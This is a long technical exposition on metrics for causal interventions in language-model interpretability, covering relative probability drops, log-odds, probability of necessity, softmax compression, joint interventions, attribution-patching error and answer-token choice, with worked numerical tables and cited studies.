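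Work in 2026 still uses a mix of measures. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports both a margin recovery ratio and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The latter is a symmetric variant of KL that compares each distribution with the average of the two and can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score replies, divides the change in the gap between a preferred and a dispreferred reply by the original gap. As with the fractional logit difference decrease, a value of 1 means that the preference has gone.

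### The relative drop as an attributable fraction

The relative drop has a causal meaning that the other measures lack. Epidemiologists use the same formula. If p₁ is the risk of a disease in people exposed to some factor and p₀ is the risk that the same people would have had without it, then the attributable fraction among the exposed is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − 1 / RR

where RR = p₁ / p₀ is the relative risk. Treating the head's clean output as the exposure and the answer "B" as the disease turns this into the relative drop.

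We need extra causal assumptions to read an attributable fraction of 0.25 as "a quarter of the cases happened because of the exposure". Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, call the name "attributable fraction" a misnomer because the ratio is purely statistical. The causal reading requires the probability of necessity (PN), the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur.

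They show that, if nothing confounds the comparison between exposed and unexposed cases, the two risks limit PN to a range. In the notation for language models, it is

max(0, P_clean − P_int) / P_clean ≤ PN ≤ min(P_clean, 1 − P_int) / P_clean

If the outcome has probability 0.80 with the cause and 0.60 without it, the probability of necessity (PN) lies between 0.25 and 0.50. Out of 100 cases, 80 would have the outcome with the cause and 60 would have it without. PN is lowest if all 60 are among the 80. Removing the cause then removes the outcome in 20 of the 80 cases, which gives 0.25. PN is highest if all 40 cases that lack the outcome without the cause have it with the cause. Then 40 of the 80 depend on the cause, which gives 0.50, and the cause prevents the outcome in the other 20 cases, which have it only without the cause.

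A positive relative drop is therefore a lower bound on PN. It equals PN if the cause never prevents the outcome, an assumption called monotonicity. The bound has mattered in court. According to Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, a federal court in California required a doubling of risk as proof that breast implants had caused a plaintiff's illness. A doubling of risk is an RR of 2, or a relative drop of 0.5, so PN is at least 50%.

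Monotonicity is a strong assumption. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups, in which the exposure raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.4 in one group and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.1 in the other. The attributable fraction for the pooled data is −0.8, yet PN is at least 0.6. Similarly, a head that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half could have a strongly negative pooled score even though most of the answers given in the clean run depended on it.

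Some papers on language models already use the probability of necessity (PN), though for other purposes. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines it for the steps of a written chain of reasoning. *Beyond Surface Structure* (2024), a study of how well models understand their input, assumes monotonicity and writes PN as a ratio that equals the relative drop when the cause is always present.

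### Applying the bounds to a sampled token

Tian and Pearl's definitions concern events that either happen or don't, while a forward pass on a fixed prompt always produces the same probabilities. Applying their bounds to an overwritten head is therefore an interpretation, and it makes sense only if the outcome is a token sampled from those probabilities. Confounding isn't a problem, because the researcher sets the head's output on a fixed prompt. But PN also depends on how the random draws in the two runs are related.

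Research on counterfactual text offers one way to match them. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) treats the sampler as a Gumbel-Max causal mechanism, which adds independent Gumbel noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. Each token is then chosen with exactly its softmax probability. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses the same mechanism to separate the randomness of sampling from the model's deterministic computation.

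Suppose both runs use the same random numbers. If "B" wins after head 1 has been overwritten, it would also have won in the clean run, where its lead over every other letter was larger. The head's clean output therefore never prevents "B", and PN is exactly 0.25. If the program instead draws new random numbers for the second run, a "B" from the clean run fails to reappear with probability 1 − 0.60, so PN is 0.40. Both values lie within the bounds, and the probabilities alone don't determine which is right. The difference fits an observation in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) that reusing the random numbers always makes the token already drawn more likely to come up again.

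Even with the same random numbers, the equality can fail. For example, removing a head might raise D's logit to 1.95 and practically eliminate "A". The probability of "B" is again 0.60, but some draws that gave "A" in the clean run now give "B". In those draws, the head's clean output prevented "B". PN is therefore 0.29, and the relative drop of 0.25 is only a lower bound on it.

The counterfactual for a direct effect is also unusual, because later components stay frozen. In the toy model with the backup head, the relative drop was 0.19 with them frozen and 0.04 when they could respond, so only the 0.04 is relevant to whether the model needed the head. Kawakami and Tian (2025), in *Mediation Analysis for Probabilities of Causation*, define a direct version of the probability of necessity and sufficiency, a companion of PN. It counts only cases in which the outcome disappears whether the mediator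 keeps its value or responds. Their direct and indirect versions add up exactly to the total, whereas ordinary direct and indirect effects generally do not.

### Probability and behaviour

The best reply to the argument for log-odds is that a model's behaviour depends on its probabilities. If a program samples from the model's distribution, a fall from 0.50 to 0.25 changes 25 answers in every 100, and a fall from 0.02 to 0.002 changes about 2. The absolute drop is therefore the right measure for predicting how often users will see a different answer. In log-odds, the second change is more than twice as large as the first, which describes the model's computation better than it describes the effect on the answers users see.

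The relative drop is useful when the answers of interest are the ones the model gave in the clean run. If the tracked token begins an unwanted reply, a fall from 0.02 to 0.002 eliminates 90% of those replies, and 90% is the natural figure to report. If a wanted answer falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the relative drop of 0.9% is correct but easy to misread, because it doesn't show that the error rate has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The log-odds drop does reflect this increase.

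This defence of probability assumes that the program samples its tokens. If it always picks the most probable token, a fall in the probability of "B" from 0.80 to 0.60, a relative drop of 0.25, doesn't change the output. Accuracy is then the measure closest to behaviour, and Heimersheim and Nanda accept it for confirming a finished hypothesis about a circuit. They advise against it when searching for components, because a single component seldom changes the top answer. For the search, they recommend computing several measures, which takes little compute compared with running the model, and they trust logit difference most when the measures give different results.

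## How softmax compresses and distorts the drop

A component adds some amount to the answer's log-odds, and softmax determines how much that changes the answer's probability. The exact formula for this conversion shows that a weak head on one question and a strong head on another can produce the same 1% relative drop.

### Removing one component

Let m be the answer's log-odds in the clean run. Solving m = log(P / (1 − P)) for P gives

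P = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

where σ is the logistic function. Say that a component is worth δ if overwriting it lowers the log-odds by δ. Then P_int = σ(m − δ), and

relative drop = 1 − σ(m − δ) / σ(m) = (1 − exp(−δ)) · (1 − P_int)

The first factor depends only on the component. The second is the combined probability of all other tokens in the intervened run, so it also depends on how confident the model was before the intervention. On the planet question, m is log 4, or 1.39, and head 1 contributes 0.98. The factors are therefore 0.62 and 0.40, and their product is the same 0.25 as before.

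Now keep the component fixed at δ = 2 and vary the question.

| Clean log-odds m | P_clean | P_int | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.9991 | 0.9933 | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.953 | 0.041 | 4.1% |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.222 | 23% |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.381 | 76% |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.007 | 0.041 | 86% |
| −7 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 86% |

The component divides the answer's odds by 7.4 in every row. At the bottom of the table, the relative drop levels off at 1 − exp(−2), or 86%, because P_int is close to 0 and the second factor is close to 1. At the top, the relative drop shrinks towards 0, falling by a factor of about 2.7 with each further unit of m. The absolute drop shrinks at both ends. It is 0.041 at both m = 5 and m = −3, although the relative drops there are 4.1% and 86% respectively.

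So the relative drop understates the effect of components when the model is confident, but it doesn't have the absolute drop's problem with improbable answers. At m = 7, the relative drop rounds to 0% for any component worth less than 1.87, even one that divides the odds by 6. Halving the answer's probability takes a component worth 7.0 at m = 7, 1.79 on the planet question and 0.72 at m = −3.

The table assumes that δ stays the same from question to question, which is simplest to justify for a head that changes only the answer's logit. If a head instead lowers the logit of one wrong answer, D, by 2, its δ is 1.43 when D has half of the wrong answers' probability in the clean run, and 0.49 when D has a tenth of it. Backup heads also reduce δ when later components can respond, so a small total effect on a confident question may come from both softmax compression and backup heads.

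### Sharp heatmaps and flat ones

On one prompt, softmax leaves the order of the heads alone but changes the distances between them:

| Component worth | Relative drop at m = 7 | At m = 0 | At m = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 46% | 62% |
| 2 | 0.58% | 76% | 86% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 96% | 98% |
| 6 | 27% | 99.5% | 99.7% |

On the high-confidence question, a head that contributes 4 scores eight times as high as a head that contributes 2. A heatmap of these scores would suggest that one head is important and three are negligible. On the other two questions, the same four heads all look important, and the strongest two are hard to tell apart. If the model gave its answer a probability near 1, a claim that only a few heads matter for some behaviour should therefore be checked in log-odds.

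A reader can often do this from published numbers. If r is the relative drop, the formula rearranges to

δ = log((1 + r · P_clean / (1 − P_clean)) / (1 − r))

Chen, Huang and colleagues reported a direct effect of 5.1% for the strongest apology head in Llama-2-13B Chat. If their measure is a probability, the size of that effect in log-odds depends on the clean value. A 5.1% drop from 0.75 lowers the log-odds by about 0.19, while the same percentage drop from 0.98 lowers them by about 1.3, nearly seven times as much.

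Heimersheim and Nanda remark that 2 logits can mean 1 percentage point or 40, but this is about absolute probability and only partly applies to the relative drop. Removing a component worth 2 logits costs about one percentage point if P falls from 0.998 to 0.988, and also if it falls from 0.0114 to 0.0016. The relative drop is 1% in the first case and 86% in the second, so it makes the component look trivial only when P starts near 1.

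They also warn that probability makes patching plots too sharp, because it exaggerates effects near a threshold and shrinks effects elsewhere. When they patch GPT-2 medium on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's location, the logit difference rises modestly around layer 17 while the probability jumps. This finding does apply to the relative drop, because on a single prompt, dividing the absolute drop by the constant P_clean rescales the axis without changing the plot's shape.

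In Zhang and Nanda's factual recall experiment, the last token of the subject had 4.33 times the effect of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. They used absolute changes in probability and patched clean activations into corrupted runs. The logistic curve is symmetric, so raising the log-odds from −m by δ adds exactly as much probability as lowering them from m by δ removes. Restoring an answer that has become improbable therefore exaggerates strong effects in the same way as damaging an answer that is nearly certain. If the log-odds start at −4, a patch that raises them by 4 increases the probability 16 times as much as a patch that raises them by 1.

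How strongly the relative drop would favour the last token depends on the clean probabilities. With a clean log-odds of 4, the drop for a component worth 4 in log-odds is 16 times the drop for a component worth 1. With a clean log-odds of 0, it is only 2.1 times as large, although the components still differ by a factor of 4 in log-odds. GPT-2 XL answered 49.0% of the facts correctly, so many of the clean probabilities were probably moderate or low. The relative drop might therefore have favoured the last token less strongly than the logit difference did.

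### Accuracy at its limits

Huang preferred log-probability to accuracy on the copying task because accuracy was so close to its ceiling. On the addition task, GPT-2 small got 0.0% of the questions right, so no intervention could lower its accuracy further. Log-probability could still change on both tasks.

The result for the addition task applies only to the absolute drop. The right answers had an average log-probability of −7.44, or a probability of about 0.0006. The absolute drop can't exceed that, but the relative drop can still take any value up to 1.

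Softmax did not compress the relative drop much in the copying task, even though accuracy was near-perfect. The average log-probability of the right word was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.44. The right word beat every other word without having most of the probability. At 0.44, a head that adds 1 to the right word's logit would score 49%. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that softmax is hiding components, and researchers have to look at P_clean itself.

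The difference in clean probability between the copying task (0.44) and the addition task (0.0006) may also have affected Huang's test of whether the five most important heads were specific to copying. Their average effect on copying was 0.412 in log-probability, which corresponds to about 0.64 in log-odds. On addition, the same effect in log-odds would lower the log-probability by almost 0.64. If a head had this effect on both tasks, subtracting its addition score from its copying score would therefore give about −0.23 instead of 0. The actual difference for the five heads was 0.139, so the evidence for specificity might look somewhat stronger in log-odds. These calculations use averages, and an answer with more than one token would complicate them.

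### Suppressing components

The ceiling hides components that work against the answer more than it hides those that support it, as the lower limit on the score implies. The formula also accepts a negative δ, so it can be used to compare a supporter with δ = 2 and a suppressor with δ = −2.

| Clean log-odds m | Supporter, δ = 2 | Suppressor, δ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.58% | −0.08% |
| 3 | 23% | −4.3% |
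| 0 | 76% | −76% |
| −3 | 86% | −467% |

At m = 7, the supporter's score is about seven times the suppressor's. The two scores are equal when P_clean is 0.5, and the suppressor's is larger when P_clean is below that.

Zhang and Nanda missed head 11.10 in GPT-2 small, one of two heads that suppress the right name, because the name's probability was only 0.03 before they restored the head and had little room to fall. When they corrupted the prompt with noise instead, the average probability was 0.13, and they detected both heads.

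Their conclusion that probability must miss suppressing components when the starting probability is near zero holds only for absolute changes. Head 11.10 lowered the probability by 0.022 from 0.03, a relative loss of about 73%. The normalised probability drop measures the effect of noising, and there it instead misses suppressors on questions that the model answers with near certainty.

Hidden suppressors can also make an incomplete circuit look complete. Heimersheim and Nanda describe how a circuit with only half of the supporting components could seem to restore full performance if it also leaves out all of the suppressing ones, and they call this an unsolved problem. Ranking heads by relative drop on confident questions makes this mistake more likely, because it finds supporters first and may give the suppressors scores that round to zero.

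### Removing two components at once

Suppose removing either of two heads lowers the log-odds by 4, and removing both lowers them by 8. The relative drops in probability from removing each head alone still don't sum to the relative drop from removing both, unless the log-odds start at exactly 4.

| Clean log-odds m | Either head removed | Sum of the two scores | Both heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
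| 5 | 26% | 53% | 95% |
| 4 | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| 0 | 96% | 193% | 99.9% |

At m = 5, removing one head lowers the log-odds to 1, so the answer is still more likely than not. Removing the second as well lowers them to −3. At m = 0, removing either head eliminates nearly all of the answer's probability, so removing the other can lower it only slightly further.

For any two supporters, setting the joint drop equal to the sum of the single drops gives

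m = (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2

If the clean log-odds are above this level, the joint drop is larger than the sum of the separate drops, and if they are below it, the joint drop is smaller. So a score of 26% doesn't mean that a head supplies 26% of the answer, and two scores of 96% don't mean that the model has nearly twice the support it needs.

The mismatch can be very large when there are many heads. If ten heads each contribute 0.7 to a total log-odds of 7, removing any one of them causes a drop of 0.09%. The ten scores add up to 0.9%, but removing all ten heads causes a drop of 50%. A supporter and a suppressor can also cancel. At m = 5, a supporter contributing 4 has a score of 26% and a suppressor contributing −4 has a score of −0.7%, but removing both leaves the probability unchanged.

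The fractions of probability that remain after each removal multiply exactly, provided that each is measured from the point where the last removal ended. At m = 5, 73.6% of the probability remains after the first removal, and 6.5% of that remains after the second, which leaves 4.8% of the original. Measured this way, the second head's drop is 93.5%, compared with 26% when it goes first. Researchers who remove heads cumulatively will therefore measure different contributions if they change the order.

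### Experiments on joint interventions

Zhang and Nanda restored several adjacent MLP layers at once and compared the effect with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. When they used noise as the corruption and measured absolute probability, the peak effect of joint restoration was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed effects for groups of 3, 5 and 10 layers. They suggest that a group may block corrupted information that single layers let through, or that several layers may perform one computation together.

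Softmax could make the joint effect larger than the summed effects even if the layers don't interact, since the patches start from a low probability. It can't be the whole explanation, because the joint effect was typically at least 20% larger across all the combinations of settings, including those that used logit difference. On a single prompt, measuring relative changes would not alter the ratio between joint and summed effects. For noising, the direction of the distortion would again depend on how high the probability was in the clean run.

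Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, studied pairs of components in GPT-2 small and larger sets in several models. They overwrote components with values from a contrasting prompt and let later components respond. For a sentence such as "The nurse said that", they used the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she", and their score is

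(ratio in the intervened run) / (ratio in the clean run) − 1

The score is exp(u) − 1, where u is the change in the logarithm of the ratio. It has no upper limit, and it is neither an absolute nor a relative probability drop. For factual questions, they also give the absolute drop as a possible measure.

They subtracted the two single scores from the joint score of each pair. The colour scale of the resulting heatmap runs from −0.0004 to 0.0048 for pairs of attention heads and from −36.84 to 10.93 for pairs of MLP layers. Yan and colleagues conclude that linear approximations don't hold in general, which is right for this score. But even if the changes u₁ and u₂ added up exactly, the difference would be

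(exp(u₁) − 1) · (exp(u₂) − 1)

If each of two components triples the ratio, each scores 2 alone and they score 8 together. The joint score therefore exceeds the sum of the single scores by 4, even though the components don't interact in the model. If this difference is negative, either one component raises the ratio and the other lowers it, or the two interact, and the heatmap doesn't distinguish these cases.

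The same conversion shrinks another of their results. They compared sets of the MLP neurons with the highest individual scores to sets chosen jointly by a gradient-based search. With up to 15% of the neurons in GPT-2 small, the individually chosen set scored 140.80 and the jointly chosen set scored 8,654.82, about 61 times as much. Converted to log(1 + score), these become 4.95 and 9.07, a ratio of less than 2.

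The remaining gap must come from interactions or from differences between prompts, because if the changes in log-ratio added up and were the same on every prompt, the neurons with the highest single scores would form the best possible set. In an experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, increasing the share of heads from 10% to 40%, in order of single score, lowered the joint score from 0.450 to 0.366. That is evidence of interaction if the added heads had positive single scores, but heads with negative single scores would lower the joint score even without interaction.

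Single scores can mislead about sets under the relative drop as well as under the other measure. The sizes of the interactions don't carry over, because the relative drop can't exceed 1 and at low probabilities it makes joint effects look smaller than the sum of the individual effects. The interactions in these experiments also include the responses of later components, which a direct effect excludes.

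Some non-additivity remains even in logit difference. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M prompts containing two symbols in different proportions and measured how the proportions shifted its preference between "various" and "successful". Removing sets of 1 to 12 heads together eliminated between 65.5% and 91.6% of the shift, depending on the order of the symbols.

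They chose these heads by testing each candidate jointly with the heads already selected. They rated each set of heads on how much of the shift disappeared when they removed the set, and on how well the set reproduced the shift when they swapped in outputs from the other proportion. Each rating is at most 1. For three of the four orderings, the two ratings summed to 0.13 to 0.17 more than for a set of the same size chosen by single-head scores. For the fourth, where one head was enough, the difference was 0.015. The single-head ranking used only one of the two criteria, so interaction between heads may not account for the whole advantage. With softmax out of the measure, choosing heads jointly brought a fairly modest gain in this experiment.

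Researchers can separate the two sources of non-additivity by reporting the log-odds drop for each head and for the whole set. If the heads' log-odds drops sum to the set's but their relative drops don't, softmax causes the non-additivity. If the log-odds drops don't sum either, the cause is how the components interact inside the model or how they affect rival tokens.

Joint searches can be slow. On one dataset, Yan and colleagues needed 2.8 minutes to rank the attention heads in GPT-2 medium by their individual scores, and almost six hours to build sets by adding the best head at each step. Their gradient-based search took 1.6 minutes and found sets nearly as good.

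### Gradient estimates near certainty

Attribution patching is a faster substitute for overwriting components one by one. A single backward pass calculates the gradient for all the components, or how much the output score changes per small change in each activation. The researcher multiplies the gradient by the planned change in a component's output to estimate that component's effect. The estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly with that output.

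The slope of log P with respect to m is 1 − P, and the relative drop starts with the same slope. The gradient estimate of both is therefore (1 − P_clean) · δ. Near P = 1 the slope is almost 0, so the estimate is tiny even if the component matters a lot.

| Clean log-odds m | Component worth | Gradient estimate | Actual relative drop | Actual log-probability drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 0.007 | 0.73 | 1.31 |
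| 0 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.96 | 3.33 |
| −3 | 4 | 3.81 | 0.98 | 3.95 |

For the relative drop, the estimate is a hundred times too small in the first row and greater than 1, which is impossible, in the other two. For log-probability, the estimate is good when P is low, but it is 40% too small at P = 0.5 and gets much worse as P approaches 1.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined such errors in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, using the log-probability of the right token as the score. They write the error as a quadratic term plus a remainder:

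error = ½ · dᵀHd + remainder

Here d is the change in the component's activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. They calculate the quadratic term with one more backward pass, which measures how the gradient changes along d. For large changes, they divide d into several steps and apply the correction at each step.

In the first row of the table, the actual log-probability drop is 1.31. The gradient plus one correction gives an estimate of 0.04, while five corrected steps give 1.21. A single correction uses only the curvature at the starting point, where the curve is nearly flat, but later steps reach the part where the probability falls quickly.

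Their experiments show a similar advantage for several steps on some tasks. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest actual effects, as a percentage of the range of actual effects. In the names task, somebody gives something to one of two people.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
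| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |

In Pythia-410M, one correction more than doubled the error, because the change in activation was too large for a quadratic approximation. On the factual task, most of the error remained even after five steps.

Zhang and Wang trace the error mainly to how the rest of the network responds, not to the curvature of the component's own activation function. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times this local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). The rest of the network includes the output softmax, but also the later attention patterns, MLPs and normalisations, and these measurements don't isolate the softmax's share.

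To detect bad estimates without running the intervention, they divide the size of the quadratic term by the size of the gradient estimate. For the output softmax alone, this reliability score works out at

½ · P_clean · δ

if δ is positive. Near certainty, a component worth only 0.6 already reaches 0.3, one of the thresholds they test. In Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad.

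Errors of this size can cause a head to be left out of a circuit. In GPT-2, head 4.11 helps to register repeated names and had the seventh-largest actual effect, but the gradient estimate was 4.4 times too small and ranked it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, and one correction moved it up to 12th. For a component with that score near P = 1, the softmax formula predicts an underestimate of about 4.9 times. The similarity between 4.4 and 4.9 may well be a coincidence, since head 4.11 works through later heads that add their own curvature.

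The finding also holds for the relative drop near P = 1, where its slope and curvature are nearly the same as those of the log-probability drop. At low probabilities the relative drop is harder to estimate, because it levels off while the log-probability drop keeps growing. For sets of components, summed gradient estimates also omit the interactions between every pair. Zhang and Wang point out that the number of extra passes needed to measure these interactions grows with the square of the number of components.

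It is better to take the gradient of the log-odds and then convert the estimated δ into a relative drop. The conversion is exact, so it removes the error from the logistic curve, though not the errors from other parts of the network. There is little reason to use a gradient for a direct effect, because swapping the head's output at the end is exact and takes very little computation.

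## Which answer options are counted

An answer's log-odds compare it with every other token in the vocabulary. Many researchers compare it with only a few tokens, usually the letters of the options. This choice alone can change the measured drop from 50% to zero.

### Two factors of one drop

Let M be the total probability of the tokens in the option set, or the option mass for short. The answer's restricted probability R is its full probability P divided by M, so P = R · M in both runs. Dividing the intervened values by the clean ones gives

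P_int / P_clean = (R_int / R_clean) · (M_int / M_clean)

Each ratio is the share that remained after the intervention, or 1 minus a relative drop, so

1 − full drop = (1 − restricted drop) · (1 − mass drop)

In the following two invented experiments, the tracked answer is A.

| | A | B | C | D | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters halved, clean run | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
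| Letters halved, intervened run | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.70 |
| C promoted, clean run | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C promoted, intervened run | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |

When all four letters lose half their probability, the full drop for A is 50%. The option mass also falls by half, from 0.60 to 0.30, so A's share of it stays at two thirds and the restricted drop is zero. The head in this experiment affects whether the model answers with a letter, but not which letter it gives.

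When C is promoted, the four letters hold all the probability in both runs, so the full drop and the drop restricted to the four letters are both 50%. If only A and B are counted, the probability of A is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 in the clean run and 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 in the intervened run, so the score is zero even though C is now the most likely answer. In the decomposition for this smaller set, the whole effect is a mass drop, because A and B together lost half their probability to C.

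The two factors can also cancel. Suppose a head favours the right letter but makes letters in general less likely. If overwriting it lowers R by 20% and raises M by 25%, the full drop is zero, since 0.80 × 1.25 = 1, and a ranking by full drop would put this head at the bottom.

### What a mass drop can mean

In the earlier comparison of replacements, zeroing the format head lowered the probability of "B" from 0.80 to 0.59, a drop of 26%. The restricted drop is zero, so the mass drop is also 26%. Zeroing the other head, which supported all the letters and gave "B" extra support, caused a drop of 67%, made up of a restricted drop of 32% and a mass drop of 51%.

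A drop in option mass doesn't always mean that a head deals with the format, though. If overwriting a head in the clean run from the first experiment lowered the logit of A by 1 and left the other logits unchanged, A's full probability would drop by 51%, its restricted probability by 36% and the option mass by 23%. The mass would fall even though the head has nothing to do with the format, because A is part of the mass and some of the probability it loses goes to tokens outside the set.

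The probabilities of the other letters show whether a head supports letters in general or only A. If it supports letters in general, overwriting it makes B, C and D less likely relative to the tokens outside the set. In the first experiment, the ratio of B's probability to that of those tokens falls from 0.25 to 0.07. If only A's logit changes, the ratio stays at 0.25.

### Centring on the letters or on the vocabulary

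The same choice arises when researchers measure a head's contribution in logits. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so a raw contribution of 2 to the logit of "B" might have no effect. Lieberum and colleagues consider removing the common part by subtracting either the head's mean contribution over the whole vocabulary or its mean over A, B, C and D.

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and a format head adds 2.08 to the logit of each of the four letters and nothing to the rest. Its score for "B" is about 2.08 after subtracting the mean over the vocabulary, and 0 after subtracting the mean over the letters. Subtracting the mean over the letters therefore misses heads that identify the letters as the relevant tokens. Subtracting the mean over the vocabulary includes those heads, but also includes heads that leave the letters' logits unchanged and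 lower those of other tokens. (Lowering the other logits increases the correct letter's probability, although the paper says these heads decrease it.) Lieberum and colleagues think a full investigation needs both means. They used the mean over the letters because they wanted to know how Chinchilla finds the correct option, not how it determines that the question calls for a letter.

Centring on either mean misses a head that suppresses one strong competitor outside the set. Suppose the 0.40 probability outside the letters in the first experiment all belongs to "The", and a head lowers the logit of "The" by 2. Overwriting this head lowers the probability of A by 72%, but the head's contribution to A is 0 when centred on the letters. It is only 0.00004 when centred on the vocabulary, because one token hardly affects a mean over 50,000 tokens.

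The problem is that a plain mean counts all tokens equally, while softmax gives more influence to probable ones. If an intervention changes the logit of each token t by a small amount Δ_t, then

change in log P(A) ≈ Δ_A − Σ_t P(t) · Δ_t

The sum is a mean weighted by the clean probabilities. For the restricted probability, it covers only the option set and uses R(t) as the weights. Centring on the four letters, which weights them equally, therefore agrees with the restricted measure only if the letters are about equally probable. If A already has nearly all of the probability among the options, the same softmax compression brings the weighted formula close to zero but leaves the letter-centred contribution unchanged.

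### Scores with two options

For an option set of two tokens, the restricted probability depends only on the logit difference:

R(A) = exp(z_A) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B)) = σ(z_A − z_B)

It therefore works as well as the logit difference on Zhang and Nanda's example of a head that raises the logits of all names. Like the format head, such a head should produce much the same output on matched prompts, so the choice of option set matters most when the head's output is replaced with zeros or a broad mean.

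The sycophancy study by Chen, Huang and colleagues also uses a two-option score, which compares the first tokens of "Apologies" and "Yes". In the earlier invented example, these tokens have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20, so F is 0.75. If overwriting a head halves both, F stays at 0.75 although three replies in five now start with some other token. If it instead moves 0.30 from "Apologies" to "I", F drops to 0.60. That looks like less sycophancy, but the new replies may well begin "I apologize". Counting "I" as an apology wouldn't solve this, because "I'm confident in my answer" starts with the same token. This is a good reason to judge whole replies as well, as Chen, Huang and colleagues did.

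### Why raw logits don't work in the ratio

As the earlier example with logits of 3 and 1 showed, a ratio of raw logits depends on an arbitrary offset. With logits of 4 and 2, the ratio can even rise above 1 or become negative:

| Added to every logit | The two logits | Ratio of logits | Restricted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 and 12 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 4 and 2 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| −2.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.50 | 0.88 |
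| −3 | 1 and −1 | undefined | 0.88 |
| −3.5 | 0.5 and −1.5 | −0.50 | 0.88 |

At an offset of −3, the denominator is zero.

The relative drop has the same problem. Suppose a component adds 2 to every logit, which doesn't change the output probabilities. Overwriting it changes the logits from 4 and 2 to 2 and 0, and the ratio rises from 0.67 to 1. The component would get a score of −50% and appear to strongly suppress the answer. Such shifts are a practical concern. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* gives the need to separate changes in the answer tokens from general trends across the vocabulary as one reason to look at probabilities.

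The only way to check whether Chen, Huang and colleagues applied a softmax before computing F is to read the code behind their scores. If they didn't, and the clean logits were 20 and 18, their largest effect of 5.1% would mean that the first logit fell by about 2. That is far more than the fall of 0.19 in log-odds calculated earlier for a probability of 0.75. Anyone who reuses the score should apply the softmax explicitly.

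### Logits and probabilities together

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* reports both logits and probabilities for multiple-choice questions. Logits better reveal components that demote an option, as with the opposing heads in GPT-2 small. Probabilities can be compared between models whose logits have different scales. They also show how likely the letters are relative to the rest of the vocabulary, which determines what the model would write if it always chose the most probable token.

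The study still takes the most probable of the four letters as the model's prediction, even when other tokens rank higher. Its plots include the highest value that any token outside these four reaches at each layer. The values come from applying the final readout to the residual stream at intermediate layers, which shows how the prediction develops without any intervention.

This was useful when the prompts labelled the options Q, Z, R and X instead of A, B, C and D. On some of these prompts, Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B first gave high values to A, B, C and D, and only switched to the right labels in later layers. A probability restricted to Q, Z, R and X would not have shown this. It would probably also understate the effect of any late component responsible for the switch. If overwriting that component left the model answering "A", the prompt's four labels could lose nearly all their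 probability but keep the same proportions, so the restricted probability would barely change.

### Several tokens for one letter

A tokenizer often has separate tokens for "B", "b" and "B" with a space in front. Suppose the model gives "B" a probability of 0.50 with the space and 0.30 without it, and an intervention changes these to 0.25 and 0.55. The drop is 50% if the researcher counts only the version with the space and −83% if they count only the version without it, even though the combined probability stays at 0.80.

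The usual solution is to add the variants' probabilities. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a competition entry on finding false statements about images, does this with five spellings each of "True" and "False". *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports many cases in which adding variants changed the top answer. For example, "B" can be the most probable single token even though "A" and "a" have a higher total probability than "B" and "b".

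That paper describes the procedure as summing logits, but its example adds probabilities, and the two methods can favour different options. Summing logits amounts to multiplying probabilities. If "A" has probability 0.60, "a" 0.001, "B" 0.10 and "b" 0.05, option A has the higher total probability, 0.601 against 0.15. But option B has the higher summed logits, because 0.10 × 0.05 is greater than 0.60 × 0.001. To combine variants correctly in logits, the program has to take the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials.

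Including many variants of each option can also introduce errors. If the token "a" is counted for option A, the English article in "a possible answer" can be mistaken for that choice.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) shows how much one space can matter, using 15 models and the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. In one version, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and a space, and the program scores the letter alone. In the other, the prompt ends at the colon, and the program scores a token that contains both the space and the letter. The two versions therefore differ in both the prompt and the scored token. The calibration error in the table is the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Confidence here is a probability restricted to the option letters.

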